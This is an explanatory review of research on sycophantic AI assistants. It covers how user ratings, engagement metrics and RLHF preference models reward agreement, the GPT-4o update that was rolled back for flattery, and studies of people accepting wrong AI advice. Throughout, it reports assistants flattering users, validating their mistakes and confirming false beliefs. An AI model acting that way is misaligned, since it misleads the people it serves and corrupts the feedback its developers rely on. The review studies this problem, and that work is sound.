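Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, set up a clearer conflict between shared values and accuracy. Participants sorted coloured shapes into two categories and gave their opinions on political statements. They also saw answers from four sources, which were presented as earlier participants but were really computer programs. For each source, they saw about 20 answers on shapes and learned whether each was right. The 97 people who could tell which sources shared their politics then sorted more shapes, choosing whose answer to see each time and expecting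 a bonus for good performance.

| Source | Correct about shapes | How often people chose it | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, accurate | 80% | 33% | 75 |
| Similar politics, guessing | 50% | 30% | 69 |
| Different politics, accurate | 80% | 24% | 63 |
| Different politics, guessing | 50% | 13% | 56 |

Marks and colleagues had people watch one source get about 16 of its 20 shapes right and another, which was only guessing, get about ten. When only the guessing source shared their politics, people chose it more often than the accurate one and rated it as more competent. A second sample showed the same pattern.

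An adviser's values can still be weak evidence of whether their factual claims are true. An adviser who wants the tenant to do well has no reason to lie to her on the landlord's behalf, so shared values help rule out that kind of dishonesty. They don't rule out honest mistakes, though, and an adviser who sympathises with her may be more likely to make mistakes in her favour.

The values a sycophantic assistant professes aren't good evidence of its motives, because it might tell a landlord that it believes in the rights of property owners. People seem to be more cautious about moral advice from AI than from other people. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes studies with 2,604 participants in total, in which even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser.

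### Encouragement as an aid to taking advice

Good advice doesn't help someone who ignores it. Suppose 100 tenants have misread their leases and will each owe a year's rent unless they give notice. If a curt correction persuades 60 of them to do so and a kind one persuades 80, the kind one saves 20 more people the rent, although both are equally accurate. But if the kind assistant agrees with 30 of the tenants to spare their feelings, and persuades 80% of the other 70, only 56 will give notice. Encouragement that slips into agreement can easily help fewer people than a curt correction would.

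The MIT researchers who distinguish numerical from verbal sycophancy are studying this trade-off. According to LaMontagne, they first measure how sycophantic leading models are, then observe how far people's opinions move when they use models with different levels of sycophancy, and finally assess how good people's decisions are. They vary how people interact with the AI independently of how it responds, and adjust its responses using both kinds of sycophancy. They also ask people how confident they are at the start and how far they recognise the sycophancy. They suggest that an unconfident new employee might benefit from more encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust a tool more if it gave only the facts.

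The project was still under way when LaMontagne wrote about it in 2026, and the article reports no results. For now, the idea that flattery helps certain people make better decisions is only a reasonable hypothesis.

There is some evidence that people are more open to disagreement from an AI that shares their values. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, asked people to decide who should receive a kidney. When a participant and the AI disagreed, the participant was more likely to switch if the AI's recommendations reflected values similar to their own. An AI with different values had more influence overall, perhaps because it disagreed with people more often. These dilemmas had no correct answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those who switched decided better. An AI that shared people's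 values might persuade them just as easily when it was wrong.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

The most direct evidence on the benefits of support comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran five studies between January and April 2026 with 3,075 people in the United States. All their assistants used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic assistant supported users' views, and the neutral assistant offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to be sycophantic by default, the researchers added a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. Two of the studies also included a challenging assistant, which questioned users' views.

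In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much they would want various kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with the sycophantic or neutral assistant and rated the support they received. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Wanted from people more than from AI | Sycophantic assistant rated above neutral |
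|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04, not significant | 0.07, not significant |

The sycophantic assistant did best on the kinds of support that people mostly seek from friends and family. The study detected no difference between the two assistants on practical advice, but with this many people, a true difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation is still possible. The figures are also users' own ratings, so they don't show that the two assistants' advice was equally good.

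In the third study, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same situation with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26).

The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something that might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm.

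People who used the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it than those who used the neutral one, and this difference grew across conversations even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier ones. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. By the end, they were almost as inclined to go to the assistant for personal advice as to friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the sycophantic assistant's effect on this preference, while feeling more certain didn't explain it.

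Feeling understood by other people usually brings wider benefits, but Ibrahim and colleagues found none from using a sycophantic assistant. People who used it showed no more intellectual humility (a willingness to accept that one may be wrong) than those who used the neutral assistant, and didn't feel more understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent about as much time with others. This difference is small, and the researchers had planned the comparison as exploratory, so it needs repeating. The three-week study was also too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

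Users of the sycophantic assistant had stronger intentions to follow its advice than users of the neutral or challenging assistant. But the researchers found that this advice focused more on the user's own interests and was less considerate of other people. Encouragement may make people readier to take advice, as its defenders hope, but in this case the advice was arguably worse.

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it gave the most objective advice. It is unclear whether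 preferring an assistant in this way shows that it benefited them.

### Trust for support and trust for judgment

Someone who has had a bad day may want to feel understood, and it would be odd to tell her that feeling understood doesn't count as a benefit. On Jacovi and Miller's account, trust is always trust that a system will do some particular thing. A person who trusts the sycophantic assistant to comfort her is trusting it to do something it does well. If it stopped comforting her, she would presumably notice and stop trusting it to, so her trust is warranted.

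Someone can have good reason to talk to an AI system after a quarrel without having good reason to trust its judgement about whether she was right or should apologise. The system would have supported her either way, so its support is almost no evidence that she behaved well.

Even trust in an AI system for comfort is justified only up to a point. Feeling good at the end of a chat is much like approving of it, so a good test of comfort would check whether people still feel better later. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between people who used the sycophantic assistant and those who used the other two.

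Some comfort also depends on trusting the assistant's judgment. If the tenant is relieved to hear that she has read her lease correctly, her relief will disappear once she learns that the assistant would have said so whether or not it was true. The same goes for praise. Sympathy depends less on this trust, because an assistant can recognise that moving house is exhausting without endorsing anything she believes about her lease.

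The distinction protects users only if they keep it in mind, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. The people who chose the sycophantic assistant because it made them feel understood, but didn't call its advice the most objective, seem to have kept it in mind. But users of the sycophantic assistant in the three-week study were also more willing to act on what it told them. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth predicted both how much people trusted a chatbot and how useful they found it, as did empathy in the sense of understanding the user's point of view. Comfort may therefore affect judgments of competence, although some people may have called a chatbot useful because it comforted them.

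A clearer test would have two stages. People would first discuss personal problems with either a supportive or a neutral assistant for a week or more. Both assistants would then answer factual questions on an unrelated subject, giving the same answers in the same tone, with some of them wrong. Users would not state their views first, so the assistants would have nothing to agree with. If people who had used the supportive assistant accepted more of the wrong answers, or checked fewer of them, the trust it gained by being supportive would have extended to its factual answers. Ratings alone couldn't show this, because people might be rating how much they liked the assistant's company.

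*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) used a similar sequence to study romance scams. Participants chatted for a week with a human partner and an AI that posed as human, and each partner then asked them to download an app. Participants trusted the AI more, but they didn't know it was an AI, so researchers testing assistants would have to tell people what they were talking to.

Researchers could also let people choose, as Marks and colleagues did, between the assistant that had supported them and an unfamiliar one with a visibly better record on the factual task. Someone who separated the two kinds of trust would use the unfamiliar assistant for facts and return to the first for sympathy.

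## Whether users' choices and ratings show that they were helped

Economists usually take the fact that people keep choosing a product as evidence that it benefits them. They call this idea revealed preference, because it assumes that people's choices reveal what they want. By this reasoning, the people who chose the sycophantic assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study were better off with it, and the tenant's thumbs-up is evidence that the first assistant helped her.

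We know not to trust the tenant's thumbs-up because we know what her lease says. The company that made the assistant doesn't know this, so it must judge the answer by her thumbs-up and perhaps by her coming back a week later. Companies that recommend posts, videos and news articles faced the same problem years before chatbots became popular.

### What clicks and viewing time show

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. The platform can't observe their happiness, so it tries to keep them viewing for longer. The paper illustrates how this can go wrong with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it.

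Each user in the model has two selves. Her considered self gets a value *v* from each item while she is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability *q*. Her impulsive self makes her view another item with probability *p*, even if she has lost interest. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. On average,

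items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In each line, the first term covers the items she views while interested. The second covers those she views afterwards, when she gains nothing and loses *W* on each. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Content | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.75) | 13 | 2 |
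| Interesting for longer (*q* = 0.923, *p* = 0) | 13 | 6.5 |
| Very moreish (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.833) | 15 | 0 |

The user views 13 items whether the platform makes its content more moreish or makes it interesting for longer, so the platform can't tell the two changes apart by how long she stays. But the extra moreishness removes more than half of her original benefit, while the longer-lasting interest adds to it. If the platform makes its content more moreish still, she views 15 items and gains nothing by visiting. Any further increase makes her stop visiting altogether, even though the platform's figures had been improving until then.

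Moreish content may also be more valuable, in which case viewing time and benefit can rise together for a while. Because the user's considered self decides whether to visit, coming back is better evidence of benefit than staying a long time. But it shows only that she expects to gain something, not how much, since she would come back for a net benefit of either 2 or 5.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what people reacted to on Twitter with what they said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the ten tweets the algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they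 wanted to see others like it.

On average, users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Those political tweets were also much angrier. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) likewise call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

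Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline. So asking people what they want may reduce the influence of impulse without reducing their liking for agreement. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and people might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

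### Asking a better question

The wording of the question also matters. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one algorithm to predict which news articles a person would actually want to read and another to predict which ones they would ideally want to read. The first was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the second was more likely to recommend personal finance tips.

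They tested the algorithms on 6,488 people. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms' recommendations differed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | Recommended what they actually wanted | Recommended what they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
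| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that counted clicks or asked about enjoyment would prefer the first algorithm, while one that asked people whether they felt better off would prefer the second. People also trusted the company's motives more with the second algorithm, which is some reason to hope that a company can serve people's considered wishes without losing their goodwill.

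These answers are immediate opinions about a single article, and nobody checked whether the finance tips improved anyone's finances. Both algorithms also did better than a random article on every measure, so even a system that targets what people are tempted to read seems to give them something they value.

### Paying people to stop

If people benefit from what they choose, taking it away should make them worse off. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They asked users how much money they would accept to stay off the site for four weeks, then had a randomly chosen group do so before the 2018 US midterm elections.

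The people who left became happier and less politically polarised, and spent more time with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, so the break wasn't good for them in every way. Afterwards, they used Facebook less and valued it less. The payment that people would accept to stay away fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. These people had plenty of experience of using Facebook, but may have had little of being without it. (The break may also simply have weakened a habit.)

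The gains in well-being from such breaks seem to be small. In two larger experiments before the 2020 election, people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks (Allcott, Stroud and Tucker, 2025). Compared with people who left for only one week, their emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider research as mixed. People's choices may overstate how much they benefit from social media, but these results don't suggest that most users are badly mistaken.

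Other recent field experiments measured engagement alongside people's political views, which are at best a partial guide to their welfare. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's opinions more conservative. People would disagree about whether that political shift was a benefit or a harm.

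The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month test of five alternative ranking algorithms with 9,386 users across three platforms. The algorithms reduced polarisation without reducing engagement, so one feed can be more polarising than another without being more engaging.

Even an effort to improve well-being can end up serving engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary campaign that changed what users saw on one platform. The recommendation system learned from their responses to the new content, and its later recommendations worked against the campaign's aim. The study measured engagement and did not determine the effect on users' welfare.

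### How ratings train an assistant

Developers of AI assistants use people's reactions to shape the model itself. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) writes this as

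P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = *F*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)),

where *y* and *y*′ are the two answers and *F* turns a larger difference in score into a higher probability. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly.

This process can turn people's slight preference into a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose people prefer an answer that confirms a user's mistake to one that corrects it 55% of the time, and the answers are otherwise the same. The confirming answer will score slightly higher. Now suppose the assistant would normally confirm the mistake 20% of the time, and the developer has it write ten answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. The user will see a confirming answer 89% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the ten will confirm the mistake (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real answers differ in many ways, and developers limit how far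 training can move a model from its starting point, so the effect should usually be weaker.

Whether ratings favour a candid assistant or an agreeable one depends on how mistaken users rate corrections and confirmations. Suppose 100 tenants ask about their leases, and 70 have read the clause correctly. A candid assistant that is always right and a sycophantic one that always agrees will both tell these 70 that they are right, and should get the same ratings from them. Suppose 12 of the 30 mistaken tenants would give a thumbs-up to a correction, but 24 would give one to a confirmation. The sycophantic assistant then gets 12 more thumbs-ups, although it is wrong about 30 leases and the candid one about none. If mistaken tenants liked corrections better, the candid assistant would get more thumbs-ups. A developer therefore needs to know how mistaken users rate answers, which an average rating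 doesn't show.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that preference data can reward agreement, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had collected to make its assistants more helpful. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The researchers then estimated how each feature affected which answer people chose.

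Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability that they preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Agreeing with users can conflict with telling them the truth when they are mistaken. "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared three kinds of reply to 266 common misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time.

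Human raters also usually preferred a response that corrected a misconception and explained the correction over one that agreed with it, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. Users who did hold them would presumably be harder to persuade.

Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

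Researchers at Meta have since questioned how much of the problem comes from raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. One collection, HH-RLHF, includes the data Sharma and colleagues used and comes from paid workers who chose answers as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena comes from members of the public who vote on replies to their own messages, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries.

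The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. This weakens the explanation, favoured by most experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, that models become sycophantic mainly because people prefer sycophantic answers. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn a general habit of agreeing even from raters who reward agreement for good reasons.

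Chatbot Arena's figure of 23.4 points is the most worrying, because its voters are the most like users giving a thumbs-up. They favoured validation most when they had made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found when people discussed their own quarrels. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models and may differ in many other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the contrast with Community Alignment suggests that a developer could collect less sycophantic preferences by changing who gives them and how.

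Replacing human raters with AI ones wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one whose judge was instructed to play down these values.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' reactions misled the company about a new version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI normally trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

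Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI relied on for the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on 25 April. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

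Test users' approval failed to reveal a serious fault, but user feedback after the release helped alert OpenAI to it. People may have grown tired of the flattery over several days, or the company may have learned more from their written complaints than from a count of thumbs-ups. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode can't show how much the new signal contributed.

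### Ratings of conversations that could do harm

OpenAI's account covers one model over a few days, while Anthropic has studied ratings over a year of ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users, meaning conversations that could lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, a user might ask whether the neighbours are spying on them and Claude might confirm it, or Claude might write every message a user sends to a partner.

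Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment, interactions with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

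The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, thumbs-ups were still more common than average. Where users seemed to have acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, thumbs-ups were much less common. Many of these users expressed regret, for example after sending a message Claude had written and realising it didn't sound like them.

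A plausible explanation is that people rate an assistant lower once they realise that it has harmed them, and someone with a false belief doesn't realise that they have been harmed. But the low ratings are partly a result of the method. Expressions of regret often helped the AI classifier to identify the harm, and people who regret what an assistant led them to do are bound to be less pleased with it.

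Some of the high ratings may have been deserved. A conversation can carry a risk of disempowerment without harming the user, and someone who wanted help with a difficult message may have been right to be grateful for it. The figures also don't measure how much users like agreement, because writing messages for people isn't sycophancy. And since users rated only the conversation they had, we can't know whether they would have rated a more careful reply lower.

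Sharma, McCain and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would reward the same behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose the best answer. This had little effect on how often the replies were disempowering. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset some of the bias in users' raw ratings.

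### What ratings get right

Defenders of ratings can reply that users are often the best judges of whether an answer helped them. The tenant knows whether an answer was too long, whether she could follow it and whether it addressed her question. Researchers and developers can also be wrong about what is good for people, for example by counting every message written with Claude's help as a harm.

Ratings also carry some information about accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and users give a thumbs-up to 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. An answer with a thumbs-up then has an 84% chance of being right, and one with a thumbs-down has a 57% chance. The thumbs-down is more informative in this example, which fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

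People don't always reward more agreement, either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, they slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two assistants.

Users can also learn from experience. Someone who asks for a recipe or code usually finds out whether it works, and can rate the assistant accordingly or stop using it. This is the best reason to treat repeated use as evidence that an assistant helps, but it applies only where people see the results. The tenant who posts her letter anyway never discovers that the first assistant was wrong. The Facebook experiment suggests that even long experience may not be enough if people have nothing to compare it with.

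Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for psychological health or well-being. People may still benefit in other ways from returning to an assistant. For example, a correct reading of a lease can save someone a year's rent without improving their score on a well-being questionnaire.

### From choosing posts to writing answers

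A developer of an assistant who sees only thumbs-ups and return visits has the same problem as the feed platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because good answers and merely pleasant ones can produce the same numbers. Khambatta and colleagues' results suggest that developers would learn more from asking users whether an answer left them better off than from asking whether they liked it.

But a better question helps less when the user is misinformed. The guest who eats too many crisps probably knows it by the end of the party. If someone asked the tenant in April whether the first assistant had left her better off, she could think carefully and still say yes. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's considered self can estimate how much she gains from a visit, but an assistant that confirms her mistakes misleads her considered self as well as her impulsive one.

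Assistants can also fit their answers to users more closely than feeds can. A feed can only select from existing posts, and it usually includes some by people who disagree with the user. An assistant writes its answer after the user states a belief, so it can agree with that belief, however unusual, and supply reasons for it. Training an assistant to win approval could therefore distort users' beliefs more than ranking posts by approval would, although no experiment described here compares the two.

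Time spent also means something different for an AI system than for a feed. More time on a feed may at least suggest that people are interested in it, but a good answer from an AI system about a lease might end the conversation in a minute, while a confusing one might lead to ten more questions.

It is easier to find out whether an assistant deserves its users' approval than whether a feed does, because many questions people ask assistants have answers that someone else can check, while nobody can look up how much a tweet was worth to its reader. If an assistant got a thumbs-up from 94 of 100 tenants, for example, its developer could, with the tenants' permission, ask a lawyer to read the leases and check the assistant's answers.

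## Whether agreement leads people to keep or accept wrong answers

The tenant had already misread the clause, and the first assistant confirmed her error. An assistant can also induce an error by talking a person out of a right answer. This would have happened if the tenant had known that she must give notice and an assistant had persuaded her otherwise.

She ends up with the wrong answer either way, but an assistant that contradicts her at least gives her a reason to check the lease again. When it agrees with her, she may reasonably think the question is settled because both opinions match.

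Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let *a* be the share of people who are right before they ask, *b* the accuracy of an adviser who judges independently, and *s* the probability that someone follows an adviser who contradicts her. The adviser induces errors in a share *a*(1 − *b*)*s* of people and corrects a share (1 − *a*)*bs*. The share who end up wrong is therefore

(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)*s* − (1 − *a*)*bs* = (1 − *a*) − *s*(*b* − *a*).

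If 70 of 100 tenants have read their leases correctly, an assistant that gives its honest opinion and is right 80% of the time will contradict 14 of the tenants who are right and 24 of those who are wrong. If half of the tenants it contradicts follow it, it misleads 7 and corrects 12, which leaves 25 wrong instead of 30. An assistant that always agrees misleads nobody but leaves all 30 wrong. The result reverses for people who are right more often than the assistant, because fewer of them end up wrong if it agrees than if it gives its honest opinion.

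This assumes that agreement has no effect on what people do next. Suppose that, without reassurance, ten of the 30 mistaken tenants would have reread their leases and found the mistake. If reassurance stops six of them from doing so, 26 end up wrong instead of 20. The harm done by confirming an error depends on what the person would have done otherwise.

### When a machine overrules a right answer

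Researchers studying automation bias mostly look for induced errors by giving people a machine whose advice is sometimes wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The product didn't exist, and the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

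| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right after a wrong suggestion. But the study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how many they would have got right without a suggestion.

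*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a similar trial with a language model. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference on the three cases with faulty recommendations would be about 28 points.

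Some of the doctors may have been leaning towards the wrong diagnosis before they saw it in the recommendation. The trial compared two groups of doctors, not each doctor's answers before and after the advice, so it can't separate errors the advice caused from errors it confirmed. A study of 223 health professionals comes closer because it included a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review that describes the study, reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so the advice must have led them to get some answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The review also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check.

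### When a machine repeats a wrong answer

To find errors that an AI system confirmed, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw its advice. Rosenbacke studied medical professionals who used an AI system to judge the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis once the system had confirmed it. These cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study, according to Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. An experimenter who looked only for errors the system had introduced would have missed them. However, the doctors might have kept many of those diagnoses without the system.

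Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same effect in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. When the system's estimate was close to an expert's own mistaken one, the expert's final answer was closer to the system's. Experts also became more confident when the two estimates matched. Under a time limit, the experts relied on the system more overall, but the effect of a match seemed to weaken, although the researchers had expected it to grow.

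If an expert's final answer is close to the system's figure, that is weak evidence on its own that the system influenced her answer. Suppose she first says 60%, the system says 58%, and the true figure is 40%. If she ignores the system and repeats 60%, she will still be close to its figure. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence, because she has no good reason to feel surer when the system has made the same mistake.

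A tumour-counting system isn't given the expert's opinion, so its errors match hers only when both happen to go wrong in the same way. But a chatbot is often told the user's opinion and can repeat it. Batista and Griffiths cite tests by Wang and colleagues in which a user simply stated a wrong belief. Models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with individual families ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

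A user's opinion can also make medical advice less accurate. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) tested six models on 1,273 exam cases. Their accuracy changed by no more than six percentage points when they held a conversation instead of answering a single question, but it fell markedly in all six when the simulated patient showed a cognitive bias. People with a mistaken idea may therefore get worse advice from an assistant than people without one, even though they need good advice more.

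### Professionals and advice that fits their views

Professionals tend to trust advice more when it fits what they already think. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended where each officer should go to help close off the area. The researchers had already interviewed officers to find out which location most would favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to head for the motorway in a fast car.

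Participants trusted the system's recommendation about 0.4 points more on a seven-point scale when it matched their professional judgment. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation.

The officers didn't dismiss advice that went against their judgment. They still rated its trustworthiness between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7. There was also no correct location, so they may have been right to prefer advice that fitted their experience. The study shows that agreement increased trust, but not that it led to errors.

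*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) is closer to the tenant's situation because it compared an AI system's advice with each participant's own diagnosis. Mental health professionals and psychology students assessed patients with the help of a mock system. They trusted and accepted its recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the system disagreed with them.

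Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Some heard that the score came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts. In the second and third studies, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others.

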